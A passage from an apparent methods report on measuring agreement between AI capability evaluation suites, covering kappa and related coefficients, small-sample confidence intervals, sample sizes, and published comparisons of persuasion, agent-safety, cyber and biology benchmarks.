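The third row of the earlier table, with seven models below on both suites and one above on the first only, is the hardest case. A fake second suite that returned "below" for every model without running any tests would produce the same counts, and so would a good suite with a slightly stricter threshold. The four counts cannot distinguish these two explanations. The defenders are right that a one-sided sample cannot show how well the verdicts distinguish models, but a kappa of 0 also looks like a finding of no agreement when the data are uninformative, as the critics say. For tables like this, it is better to print the counts and state that kappa cannot be estimated usefully than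 to print the zero.

Part of the dispute arises because researchers use kappa for different purposes. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* points out that some treat it as a property of a population, while others only want to describe the agreement in their sample. A kappa from eight models, half of them above the threshold, can be generalized to future models only if a similar share of those will be above it. Vanbelle and colleagues consider it essential to report each rater's share of positive results alongside kappa. For two suites, this means reporting how many models each suite places above the threshold.

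### Alternative coefficients

The main alternatives keep the form of Cohen's formula but define chance agreement differently. Vanbelle and colleagues explain several of them by imagining that each rater, here a suite, tosses a coin. For Cohen's kappa, each suite has its own biased coin, which comes up "above" as often as that suite gave "above" verdicts.

The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) calculates chance agreement as if each suite reached its verdicts by tossing a fair coin. Chance agreement is therefore always 0.5, and the formula reduces to 2p_o − 1, which is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of models. For any table with seven agreements and one disagreement, it is 6/8, or 0.75. PABAK removes the dependence on the mix of verdicts, but only by discarding everything except percent agreement, and Vanbelle and colleagues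 note that researchers rarely use it for this reason.

Scott's pi models both suites as tossing the same biased coin, which lands "above" at their average rate, p̄. In the running example, seven of the sixteen verdicts are "above", so p̄ is 7/16. Two tosses differ with probability 2 × 7/16 × 9/16, or 0.492, and pi is 1 − 0.125/0.492, or 0.746. Pi measures how interchangeable the suites are, so a difference in strictness lowers it. In the earlier example where the first suite alone placed four models above, Cohen's kappa was 0.20, but pi is 0. Pi may therefore suit a developer who plans to replace one suite with another without changing either threshold.

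Krippendorff's alpha measures the same thing as pi but adds a correction for small samples. It uses the probability that two of the sixteen verdicts, drawn at random without replacement, differ. That probability is 16/15 times the figure used for pi, or 0.525, so alpha is 1 − 0.125/0.525, or 0.762. The correction matters only when there are few models. With a hundred models, the factor would be 200/199, and alpha and pi would be nearly identical.

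Gwet's AC1 uses a different model of chance, in which raters classify some subjects with certainty and guess on the others. Agreement can be due to chance only if at least one rater guessed, and a guess matches the other rater's verdict half the time. Gwet cannot observe how often raters guess and so estimates it from how evenly the verdicts are divided, using 4p̄(1 − p̄). This is 1 when half the verdicts are "above" and 0 when all the verdicts are the same. Chance agreement is half of this estimate, 2p̄(1 − p̄). AC1 is meant to measure the agreement that remains after removing chance agreement.

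The coefficients give these results for the three mixes with seven agreements and for the case where all eight models fall on one side:

| | 3 both, 1 first only, 4 neither | 1 both, 1 first only, 6 neither | 0 both, 1 first only, 7 neither | All 8 on one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 | undefined |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
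| Scott's pi | 0.75 | 0.59 | −0.07 | undefined |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0 | undefined |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1 |

When the mix of verdicts is nearly even, the choice of coefficient hardly matters. As the mix becomes more one-sided, kappa, pi and alpha fall while AC1 rises. In the third column, AC1 is 0.86 although the suites never agreed on a verdict of "above" for any model. In the last column, AC1 and PABAK equal 1. They would also equal 1 for the Beam comparison, where there was no evidence that either test could separate any of the models.

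*High Agreement and High Prevalence* objects that AC1's chance term can never exceed 0.5, even if some of the raters classify entirely at random. Vanbelle and colleagues relay another criticism, that the term equals the expected disagreement under Scott's definition, so the formula compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. If two suites each give "below" at random 90% of the time, regardless of the model, they agree on 82% of models. Kappa is then correctly 0, but AC1 is 0.78.

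Capability suites also don't fit the idea of a rater who is sometimes certain and sometimes guesses. A doctor who can't read a scan may guess, but a suite always compares a score with a fixed threshold. Chance enters through the score, and it mostly affects verdicts on models close to the threshold. An uneven split of verdicts may only mean that the thresholds were far from the models' scores, so it doesn't show that verdicts near the threshold were reliable.

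Vanbelle and colleagues advise using Cohen's kappa when the same raters classify all the subjects, as two suites do when both are run on the same models. They also recommend reporting several coefficients, because each reflects a different aspect of the disagreements. With only eight models, though, five coefficients add little to the table they are calculated from. For most purposes, it is enough to report the table's four counts along with percent agreement, positive agreement and Cohen's kappa. A reader who prefers pi or AC1 can calculate it from the counts.

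### Why the usual labels do not fit

Published kappas often come with a label from a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. Values of 0 or less are "poor", those up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* recounts that Landis and Koch admitted the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

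On this scale, the two suites in the running example have "substantial" agreement. If model 4 had scored just above the second threshold, kappa would be 1 and the label "almost perfect". If model 3 had instead narrowly missed that threshold, kappa would be 0.50 and the label "moderate". A small change in one model's score can therefore raise or lower the label by a category. The interval around kappa is also very wide with eight models.

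Vanbelle and colleagues object to such labels in general because the level of agreement needed depends on the use. A value of 0.70 might be acceptable for heart-rate readings from recreational runners but too low in medicine. Deciding whether a model needs safeguards against misuse presumably requires a stricter standard too. The labels also ignore uncertainty, since a coefficient of 0.71 is "substantial" whether its interval starts at 0.69 or 0.49.

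Researchers also apply the scale to measures it was not designed for. Vanbelle and colleagues use a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. Average agreement between pairs is 73%, which would be "substantial" on the scale, while kappa is 0.45, which is "moderate". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so the labels are inappropriate for AC1. In the second column of the comparison above, the same eight pairs of verdicts are "moderate" by Cohen's kappa, "substantial" by the prevalence-adjusted kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1, so a researcher could choose whichever measure gives the most flattering label.

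With so few models, a single disagreement can also rule out a label. When two suites agree on seven of eight models, kappa can only be 0, 0.60, 0.71 or 0.75, depending on how many models are above. None of these values is "almost perfect", so two suites can earn that label on eight models only by agreeing on all of them. With ten models and one disagreement, kappa can reach 0.80 at most, which is still "substantial". Two suites need at least eleven models to disagree once and still be "almost perfect".

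## How wide the interval around kappa becomes

The two suites in the running example have a kappa of 0.75. Like percent agreement, kappa needs an interval when it is used to describe untested models. The interval is harder to calculate for kappa because observed agreement and chance agreement are both estimated from the same eight models. The formulas in most statistical software assume a large sample, and with eight models they can return impossible values or an interval of zero width.

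### Large-sample standard errors

The simplest formula treats chance agreement as a known number, so that only observed agreement varies from sample to sample:

SE = √(p_o(1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e)

For the running example, the standard error is √(0.875 × 0.125 / 8) / 0.5, or 0.23. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated kappa of 0.75, from 0.29 to 1.21. Kappa cannot exceed 1, so an analyst can cut the interval off there. The lower limit, which matters more to anyone who wants to rely on the agreement, stays at 0.29.

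Chance agreement is not really known, since it depends on how many models each suite happened to place above its threshold. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, reported that the formulas then in use were wrong and seemed to overestimate the error, and they derived a replacement. It uses the delta method, which approximates the variance of a complicated quantity from the variances of its parts. *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters* gives a more readable version in terms of the observed disagreement, *D* = 1 − p_o, and the chance disagreement, *C* = 1 − p_e:

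SE² = (1/n) × [σ_D² / C² − 2Dσ_CD / C³ + D²σ_C² / C⁴]

Here σ_D² is *D*(1 − *D*), and the first term alone is the simple formula. The other two terms allow for error in chance agreement. They use a sum calculated for each model, which is the share of the second suite's eight verdicts that differ from the first suite's verdict on that model, plus the share of the first suite's verdicts that differ from the second suite's verdict on it. This sum is 1.125 for models 1 to 4 and 0.875 for models 5 to 8. Its variance across the eight models is σ_C², and its covariance with disagreement is σ_CD. Both happen to be 0.0156. The three terms are then 0.4375, −0.0313 and 0.0039, which gives a standard error of 0.226 and an interval of 0.31 to 1.19.

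The fuller formula therefore changes little here. NCSS's *Confidence Intervals for Kappa*, part of a statistics program's manual, also finds that the two formulas often give similar results and notes that people use the simple one for planning. Both formulas depend on very few disagreements, which is a bigger problem than the choice between them. Model 4 alone contributes 87% of the variance in the fuller formula.

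The fuller formula can also fail completely. If the first suite places one of eight models above and the second places none, kappa is 0 and the fuller standard error is also 0. The interval is then the single point 0, which wrongly implies certainty that the suites agree no more than expected by chance. The simple formula gives −1.83 to 1.83 for the same table.

Vanbelle and colleagues warn that many software packages report a standard error that is valid only for testing whether kappa is zero. They expect confidence intervals built from it to be too narrow. In the running example, that standard error is 0.34, so the interval would instead be too wide.

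Their caution about two observers and fewer than 30 patients also applies to kappa. In their fetal heart-rate example, two of the obstetricians agree on 17 of the 20 recordings, which gives a kappa of 0.69 with a delta-method interval from 0.38 to 1.00. Even with a sample two and a half times the size of the running example, the interval runs from "fair" to "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale.

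### Samples without a disagreement

These intervals fail mainly because a small sample often contains no disagreement. Suppose the true kappa is 0.8 and each suite places half of all models above its threshold. The suites then agree on 90% of models in the long run, and 43% of samples of eight models contain no disagreement. In those samples, kappa is 1 (or undefined, in the rare samples where all eight models fall on one side) and both standard errors are zero, so the interval excludes the true value. The Wald interval failed in the same way at 90% agreement, and the simple interval's coverage is again only 56%.

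Published simulations with slightly larger samples show the same failure. *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters* reports results for two raters who sort ten subjects into five categories, with a true kappa of 0.8. The delta-method interval contained the true value in 81% of samples, compared with 96% when there were 40 subjects. The simulation sets the raters to agree on 84% of subjects on average, so about 17% of the ten-subject samples contain no disagreement. Almost all of the misses must have come from those samples.

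The same simulations were used to test two transformed intervals. Each converts kappa to a scale on which its distribution is closer to normal, computes the interval there and converts the limits back. With ten subjects, coverage was 98% for the arcsine transformation and 97% for the Fisher transformation, which is commonly used for correlations. But both formulas divide zero by zero when the raters never disagree, so such high coverage is possible only if the simulation left those samples out or dealt with them by a separate rule. *Measuring Agreement Using Guessing Models and Knowledge Coefficients* states that its own simulations discard any sample in which all the ratings are identical, because its interval does not work for them.

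The transformed intervals are also too wide to tell us much in the running example. The arcsine interval runs from −0.08 to 1 (truncated at 1), and the Fisher interval runs from −0.40 to 0.98. The two methods perform almost equally well in simulation, but their lower limits for the same eight models differ by 0.32.

### Why resampling doesn't help

The bootstrap estimates the interval without a formula for the standard error. It draws eight models at random from the eight, with repeats allowed, and computes kappa for the new set. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the kappas form the interval. Each draw has to keep a model's two verdicts together. Zapf, Castell and colleagues tried an algorithm for Krippendorff's alpha that does not keep this link, and its median coverage was 60% even with 100 subjects (*Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, 2016).

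With one disagreement, the kappa of each bootstrap resample depends mostly on how many times model 4 is drawn. Model 4 is missing from 34% of resamples, since (7/8)⁸ = 0.34, and appears once in 39%, twice in 20% and three times in 6%. Resamples without it contain only agreements, so nearly all of them give a kappa of exactly 1. The resulting interval is 0.16 to 1. Its upper limit would be 1 whatever the true kappa was, because far more than 2.5% of resamples contain no disagreement.

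If the suites agree on all eight models, no bootstrap resample can contain a disagreement. Kappa is then 1 in every resample where it is defined, and the interval has zero width, as it does when computed from the standard errors. Anglin tested the basic bootstrap interval on a simple proportion. With ten cases and a true rate of 95%, the interval contained the true rate only 38% of the time. About 60% of such samples contain no failures, and in all of them the interval has zero width at 100%.

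Zapf and colleagues cite an earlier simulation study that recommends the bootstrap for two raters and two categories. In their own simulations, coverage was close to 95%, but they used 50 to 200 subjects and at least three raters. Those results are poor evidence about samples of eight, where the data are much more likely to show no disagreement. If two suites agree on 90% of models, the chance of seeing no disagreement is about 43% among eight models, compared with 0.5% among 50.

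Anglin's proposed repair is to add one imaginary case to each of the four cells before resampling. This restored coverage for F1, a machine learning measure with the same formula as positive agreement, in samples of 30 or more. Those tests don't show that it works for kappa with eight models. The four imaginary models would make up a third of the enlarged table and lower its kappa from 0.75 to 0.50.

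### Counting every possible table

With so few models, there is no need to approximate the distribution of kappa. Eight models can fall into the four cells of a two-by-two table in only 165 ways. If the true probabilities of the cells are π_a, π_b, π_c and π_d, the probability of any one table is

8! / (*a*! *b*! *c*! *d*!) × π_a^*a* × π_b^*b* × π_c^*c* × π_d^*d*

A short program can compute this probability and the kappa for all 165 tables. The calculation needs an assumption about the true mix of verdicts. If each suite places half of all models above, the two agreement cells each have probability (1 + κ)/4 and the two disagreement cells each have (1 − κ)/4. These are the chances of each sample result for two possible true values:

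| Kappa in the sample | True kappa 0.4 | True kappa 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 42.7% |
| 0.75 | 10.8% | 20.9% |
| 0.60 or 0.71 | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Below 0.60, or undefined | 74.8% | 19.6% |

An observed kappa of 0.75 is about twice as likely if the true value is 0.8 as if it is 0.4, which is weak evidence that the true value is the higher one. The difference matters a great deal in practice because, with this mix, suites disagree on 30% of models at a true kappa of 0.4 and on 10% at 0.8.

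The same comparison works with percent agreement. The suites agree on at least seven of eight models in about 26% of samples if the true kappa is 0.4, and in about 81% if it is 0.8. An evaluator who accepted any pair of suites that agreed on seven or more models would therefore accept a pair with a kappa of 0.4 about one time in four. Requiring agreement on all eight would lower that to 6%, but would also reject a pair with a kappa of 0.8 57% of the time.

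The enumeration gives an interval for kappa in the same way that it gives the exact interval for percent agreement. For the running example, the interval is 0.03 to 0.99. If model 4 had scored above both thresholds, kappa would be 1 and the interval would be 0.26 to 1. Unlike the earlier methods, enumeration still gives a usable interval when the suites agree on every model.

The assumption that the true mix is half and half is weak, because eight models provide little evidence about the mix. A more cautious method finds limits that hold for any mix. *Exact one-sided confidence limits for Cohen's kappa as a measurement of agreement* does this for two raters and two categories with the Buehler method, which ranks all the possible tables by an approximate limit and then adjusts the limits until they hold even for the least favourable mix. The paper justifies the extra work on the grounds that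 standard-error and bootstrap intervals are not guaranteed to reach their stated coverage.

Another family of intervals assumes that both raters give positive verdicts at the same rate. *Evaluation of confidence intervals for the kappa statistic* calculates how these intervals perform when that assumption fails. One of them, based on a goodness-of-fit test, remains acceptable as long as the raters' rates differ by less than ten percentage points. In the running example, the observed rates are 50% and 37.5%, a gap of 12.5 points. There is no particular reason to expect suites with separately chosen thresholds to share a rate.

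### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis doesn't require a fixed mix, because it puts a prior on all four cell probabilities together. This prior is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes, and it works like adding imaginary models to the table. To get the interval, one draws many sets of four probabilities from the updated distribution, calculates kappa for each and takes the middle 95% of the kappa values.

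Adding half an imaginary model to each cell is a fairly neutral choice. It implies the same uniform prior on the agreement rate that the Bayesian interval for percent agreement uses. In the running example, the counts of 3, 1, 0 and 4 become 3.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 4.5, and the 95% interval for kappa is about 0.09 to 0.94.

As with percent agreement, a prior that favours agreement changes the interval a great deal. Suppose an evaluator adds eight more imaginary agreements, four in each agreement cell. The counts become 7.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 8.5, and the interval is about 0.43 to 0.97. The lower limit rises by 0.34 even though the evaluator has tested no more models. If a policy required kappa to be above 0.4, the evaluator could claim to meet it with the second prior but not with the first.

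Earlier comparisons of similar suites could justify the second prior, but an evaluator who uses it should also report the interval from the neutral prior, so readers can see how much the choice of prior affected the interval.

The methods compare as follows. The second column shows what would happen if model 4 had scored above both thresholds.

| Method | Running example, kappa 0.75 | Agreement on all eight, kappa 1 |
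|---|---|---|
| Simple standard error | 0.29 to 1.21 | 1 to 1 |
| Fuller standard error | 0.31 to 1.19 | 1 to 1 |
| Bootstrap | 0.16 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Enumeration, true mix half and half | 0.03 to 0.99 | 0.26 to 1 |
| Bayesian, neutral prior | 0.09 to 0.94 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| Bayesian, eight imaginary agreements | 0.43 to 0.97 | 0.60 to 1.00 |

Enumeration and the neutral prior are the better defaults. They rest on different assumptions but give similar intervals, and neither interval shrinks to zero width when the suites agree on every model. For the running example, both intervals run from little better than chance to nearly perfect agreement. The standard errors put the lower limit near 0.3, but they look this precise only because they apply a large-sample formula to eight models.

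### How many models would be enough

The large-sample formula is more useful for planning, because the samples it recommends are usually large enough for it to work. Cohen's original approximation could serve for this, but Cantor, writing on sample sizes for kappa studies, credits the 1969 variance formula with making such calculations feasible. To estimate kappa to within *w* either way, the simple version requires

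*n* = (1.96 / *w*)² × p_o(1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)²

If each suite places half the models above and the true kappa is 0.8, p_o is 0.9 and p_e is 0.5. A margin of 0.2 then requires 35 models and a margin of 0.1 requires 139. When the two suites have the same even mix, the fuller formula gives identical numbers. Other assumptions raise the requirement:

| Share of models above on each suite | True kappa | Models for ±0.2 | Models for ±0.1 |
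|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.8 | 35 | 139 |
| Half | 0.4 | 81 | 323 |
| One in ten | 0.8 | about 100 | about 400 |

The last row, which uses the fuller formula, requires nearly three times as many models as the first row because few models are above either threshold, and kappa depends heavily on those few. With that mix, every model would be below both thresholds in 37% of samples of eight models, and kappa would be undefined.

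With fifteen models, about the most an evaluator might collect, the margin would be about 0.3 under the table's most favourable assumptions. That figure is optimistic, because the suites would agree on all fifteen models in about 21% of samples, and the formula would then give a margin of zero.

A less ambitious goal is to tell a poor pair of suites from a good one without estimating kappa precisely. With an even mix, 28 models are enough to separate a true kappa of 0.4 from one of 0.8 by the usual standards. An evaluator would accept the suites if they agreed on at least 24 of the 28 models. A pair with a kappa of 0.4 would pass about 5% of the time, compared with 86% for a pair with a kappa of 0.8.

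Running more suites on the same models also adds information, and Vanbelle and colleagues generally recommend more than two observers, but the gain is limited. They calculate how many patients a study needs to estimate a percent agreement of about 80% to within five points either way, when 35% of cases are abnormal. With three observers the study needs 144 patients, and with eight it still needs 95. The result would also be the average agreement over all pairs of suites, while a developer who wants to replace one suite with another needs the figure for that pair.

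All these requirements count independent models, so an evaluator whose set includes several models from one family would need more.

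## What has been found when several tests were run on the same models

Most studies that run several tests on the same models compare rankings, not verdicts. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. If no scores are tied,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

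where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models.

Rank correlation ignores thresholds, so it can't establish whether two suites' verdicts agree. In the running example, the two suites might rank all eight models identically and still disagree about model 4 because the second threshold is stricter. Two tests that rank the models quite differently will still give matching verdicts if every model is above both thresholds. A ranking study can show whether two tests respond to the same differences between models. If they don't, their verdicts will agree reliably only if the thresholds put nearly every model on the same side.

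### Weak agreement between persuasion tests

Persuasion is one of the few dangerous capabilities with many public tests. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine of them on fifteen models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6-Sol, in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. In one test the model plays a con artist asking for money, and in another it argues for an opinion on a social issue. Whenever a test needed a model as the target or judge, they used the same two models, which should raise agreement between the tests if it has any effect.

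One test was set aside as unreliable. Across the other eight, the mean rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.25, with an interval over models of 0.00 to 0.50. The highest correlation for any pair was 0.73. Noise in the scores explains little of the low average, since correcting for it raises the mean only to 0.29. For comparison, 0.7 is a common reference value for two tests of the same thing.

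Agreement was weaker still among the five frontier models, where the mean correlation between tests was 0.00 (interval −0.16 to 0.19), compared with 0.35 among the ten smaller models that the researchers ran on their own machines. The interval for the frontier models looks too narrow. The standard error of a rank correlation between two unrelated tests is about 1/√(*n* − 1), or 0.5 with five models. Averaging over 28 pairs of tests reduces this error, but by less than it would if the same five models did not appear in every pair. The interval appears to come from resampling the tests' questions. If so, it leaves out the uncertainty from having only five models.

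The frontier models were also closer together in general ability. They covered about a third of the smaller models' range on the study's own capability score, so small differences could reorder them. Most tests put the smallest models near the bottom, which accounts for much of the agreement in the full set. The study is fair evidence that these tests agree less about frontier models than about a mixed set, but it can't show that agreement at the frontier is exactly zero.

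A smaller study by Zaman and colleagues, which Dementaviciute and colleagues cite as the closest earlier work, also found little agreement. It tested six models in six manipulation scenarios, and the mean correlation between the rankings was 0.055.

### Refusals

Persuasion tests disagree partly because some models refuse certain tasks but not others. Dementaviciute and colleagues score a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that persuades nobody. Claude-Fable-5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused every game of MakeMeSay, one of those three tests, in which the model has to trick another into saying a secret word.

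Leaving out refused and empty attempts raises the mean correlation from 0.25 to 0.34, an increase of 0.09 (interval 0.06 to 0.14). More than half of the increase comes from one model's result on MakeMeSay, one of 120 combinations of model and test.

These figures count only direct refusals, but models also decline less openly. In a test called False Claim, the model has to write a paragraph that supports a false statement. GPT-5.6-Sol hardly ever refused outright, but it corrected the statement in 64% of its paragraphs. Across the fifteen models, the share of paragraphs declined in either way ranged from 12% to 84%, and models that declined more often scored lower (ρ = −0.81). When the researchers scored only the paragraphs that supported the false statement, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63%, and False Claim's mean correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26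 to 0.38. That comparison isn't entirely fair, since a model that declines most requests may go ahead only with the easier ones, but the change is large.

Models' willingness to answer harmful prompts also varies between tests of other dangers. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the harmful prompts in one set of biology questions, and only 15% did so in another.

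As on ABC-Bench, the rule for scoring refusals can determine the verdict on a model. Claude-Fable-5.1 scores zero on MakeMeSay under the study's rule, but would get the highest possible score under OpenAI's. Neither result measures its ability to manipulate. Developers can avoid the problem by testing a model before its final safety training, but outside evaluators usually get only the released version.

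### Correlations that disappear with more models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how results from a few models can mislead. It compares tests of how safely models behave as agents, meaning systems that act through software tools. These tests measure conduct more than dangerous capability, but the statistical problem is the same. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe. AgentHarm gives the model harmful tasks to carry out and scores how much it completes.

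With seven models, the correlation between the two tests was −0.64. Models that were better at recognising harmless records as harmless also completed more of the harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With eighteen models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the eighteen, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about what chance would produce if the two tests were unrelated.

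Even eighteen models were not enough to establish the correlation reliably. When Wang and colleagues removed one developer's models at a time, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. The eighteen models came from only eight developers, so removing one developer could take out several related models.

In an earlier comparison, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ranked twelve models on four agent-safety tests, including AgentHarm. It measured agreement with Kendall's W, which summarises the agreement among several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. W was 0.10, which corresponds to a mean rank correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of tests. Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, so the tests agreed less than chance would usually give. The *p*-value was 0.94, which means that unrelated rankings would agree at least this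 much 94% of the time and less than this 6% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the tests oppose one another.

Dementaviciute and colleagues follow *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right* (Perlitz and colleagues, 2025), which recommends using at least ten models spread over a range of performance. That paper showed that measured agreement depends on which models a study includes, how many there are, and whether it compares the whole ranking or only the top. Ten is best read as a minimum, because the standard error for two unrelated tests is still about 0.33 with ten models, so a correlation of 0.6 could easily be chance. The recommendation is also for comparing rankings. Verdicts carry less information than ranks, and estimating kappa to within 0.2 takes 35 models or more. Including a range of performance also complicates the comparison of danger tests, because the weak models that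 widen the range tend to raise agreement.

### Verdicts from published cyber scores

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) comes closer to comparing verdicts. The lab tested eighteen models on several cyber suites and proposed warning thresholds for two of them: Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, and PACEBench, in which the model attacks systems with real vulnerabilities. All eighteen models were on the safe side of both thresholds, so agreement is 100%, with an exact interval of 81% to 100%, and kappa is undefined. Despite the matching verdicts, the lab said it could not rule out that frontier models had crossed its warning lines.

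The same publication reports each model's scores on PACEBench and on four tests of cybersecurity knowledge, so other thresholds can be tried. One simple rule is to set each test's threshold so that the six highest-scoring models fall above it and the other twelve below. This ensures that every test produces both verdicts, and it prevents choosing cut-offs that make a particular pair of tests appear to agree more closely, but the thresholds do not indicate danger. Where the laboratory ran a model both with and without extended reasoning, the calculation uses the scores with it.

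Each test places a third of the models above, so chance agreement is (1/3)² + (2/3)², or 5/9. If that is also the true share, kappa depends only on the agreement rate, and the exact interval for percent agreement converts directly into one for kappa. PACEBench compares with the four knowledge tests as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Knowledge test | Both above | PACEBench only | Knowledge test only | Neither | Percent agreement | Kappa |
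|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpsEval | 6 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 100% (81% to 100%) | 1.00 (0.58 to 1) |
| CyberMetric | 5 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 89% (65% to 99%) | 0.75 (0.22 to 0.97) |
| SecEval | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 78% (52% to 94%) | 0.50 (−0.07 to 0.86) |
| SecBench | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 67% (41% to 87%) | 0.25 (−0.33 to 0.70) |

Kappa runs from 0.25 to 1 for tests that are all meant to measure cybersecurity knowledge. But the intervals overlap so much that eighteen models are too few to show which knowledge test agrees best with PACEBench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.0% on SecBench, just below the sixth-placed models at 91.1%. Lowering the SecBench threshold to include DeepSeek-R1 raises kappa from 0.25 to 0.40.

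The real uncertainty is greater, because the thresholds depend on the scores and many of the models are related. Six of the eighteen models are Qwen models from Alibaba, and four are Llama models from Meta. These two families account for ten of the twelve models below the PACEBench threshold.

Rankings and verdicts are only loosely connected when the same rule is applied to the scores that Wang and colleagues published. If each test flags the six least safe of the eighteen models, R-Judge and AgentHarm agree on twelve models and kappa is 0.25, although their rank correlation is only 0.02. AgentHarm and a third test, InjecAgent, which measures resistance to instructions hidden in an agent's data, agree on ten models. This is exactly the number expected by chance, so kappa is 0.

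### Biology tests and expert scores

Biology tests usually come with the average score of human experts, which can serve as a threshold. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, written when GPT-5 was among the leading models, counts how many models scored higher than the experts on three tests. Four did on BioLP-Bench, which asks models to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. Two did on CloningScenarios, which asks about planning DNA cloning experiments. None did on SeqQA, which covers DNA and protein sequences. GPT-5 came closest, scoring 71.5 against the experts' 79.

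These totals limit how well the tests can agree, whichever models passed. BioLP-Bench and CloningScenarios must disagree on at least two models. If both models that passed CloningScenarios also passed BioLP-Bench, positive agreement is 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), or 67%. If neither did, the tests disagree on six models and positive agreement is 0%. Every model scored below the threshold on SeqQA, so its kappa with either of the other tests is 0, which is uninformative.

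Expert scores are also a poor substitute for danger thresholds, because they depend heavily on how hard the questions are for people. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* notes that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own specialities. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, the expert score is 60%, and AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* puts OpenAI's older model o1 at about 87%. The comparison can also depend on a skill that has little to do with biology. SecureBio points out that every task in ABC-Bench involves programming in Python, and that models outpaced the experts most consistently in coding.

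Nobody has yet agreed on a better cut-off. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common danger thresholds from the harm a model could be expected to cause. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to set a numerical threshold.

Newer models have made many older tests uninformative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), analysed individual tasks with item response theory, which jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. Many tasks no longer separated the models, but a set of harder ones still did. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter most for real-world risk.

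Agreement between biology suites would therefore be more informative on the harder tasks, and some evidence suggests it would be lower there. When SecureBio tested a model before its release, the model outscored the experts on all the question-and-answer tests, but results from two suites of practical, multi-step tasks were less conclusive.

### General capability as a common cause

Scores on two tests can agree because both depend on general capability, even if the tests have nothing else in common. A model that reasons well and follows instructions is likely to do better on a cyber suite, a biology suite and a school mathematics exam. If general capability is the only link between two tests, their correlation should be roughly the product of the two tests' correlations with general capability.

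Two of the persuasion tests fit this pattern closely. In Subjective Opinion, the model argues for a debatable claim, and in Reduce Meat it tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. Dementaviciute and colleagues measured general capability with a test of knowledge and reasoning and a test of instruction-following. Subjective Opinion correlated with that measure at 0.90 and Reduce Meat at 0.63. The product is 0.57, and the observed correlation between the two tests was 0.56. A partial correlation removes the part that capability explains:

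ρ₁₂·C = (ρ₁₂ − ρ₁C ρ₂C) / √((1 − ρ₁C²)(1 − ρ₂C²))

For this pair it was −0.01, so nothing was left of their apparent agreement.

Differences in capability can also hide agreement between tests. False Claim correlated with capability at −0.57, because the more capable models declined its task more often. Adjusting for capability raised the test's correlation with Reduce Meat from −0.11 to 0.39. Across all eight reliable tests, the adjustment lowered the mean correlation from 0.25 to 0.15. The change in the mean understates the effect on individual pairs, because some correlations rose while others fell.

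In the largest of these studies, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, and dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or sensitive to formatting. They computed uncertainty intervals by resampling whole model families, to account for similar scores among related models. Model rankings often correlated as strongly between tests of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, as between tests of the same capability. Rankings on tests of the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often correlated weakly and sometimes negatively. The pattern held when they analysed older and newer models separately.

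Desai and colleagues don't take the weak correlations as proof that the safety tests are badly made, because a concept like bias may cover several distinct things. The same could be true of "cyber capability", which includes both finding vulnerabilities and moving through a network. But dangerous capability suites reward competence, so they probably correlate with each other more like the capability tests do. High agreement between them would then be unsurprising, and weak evidence that they measure the same danger.

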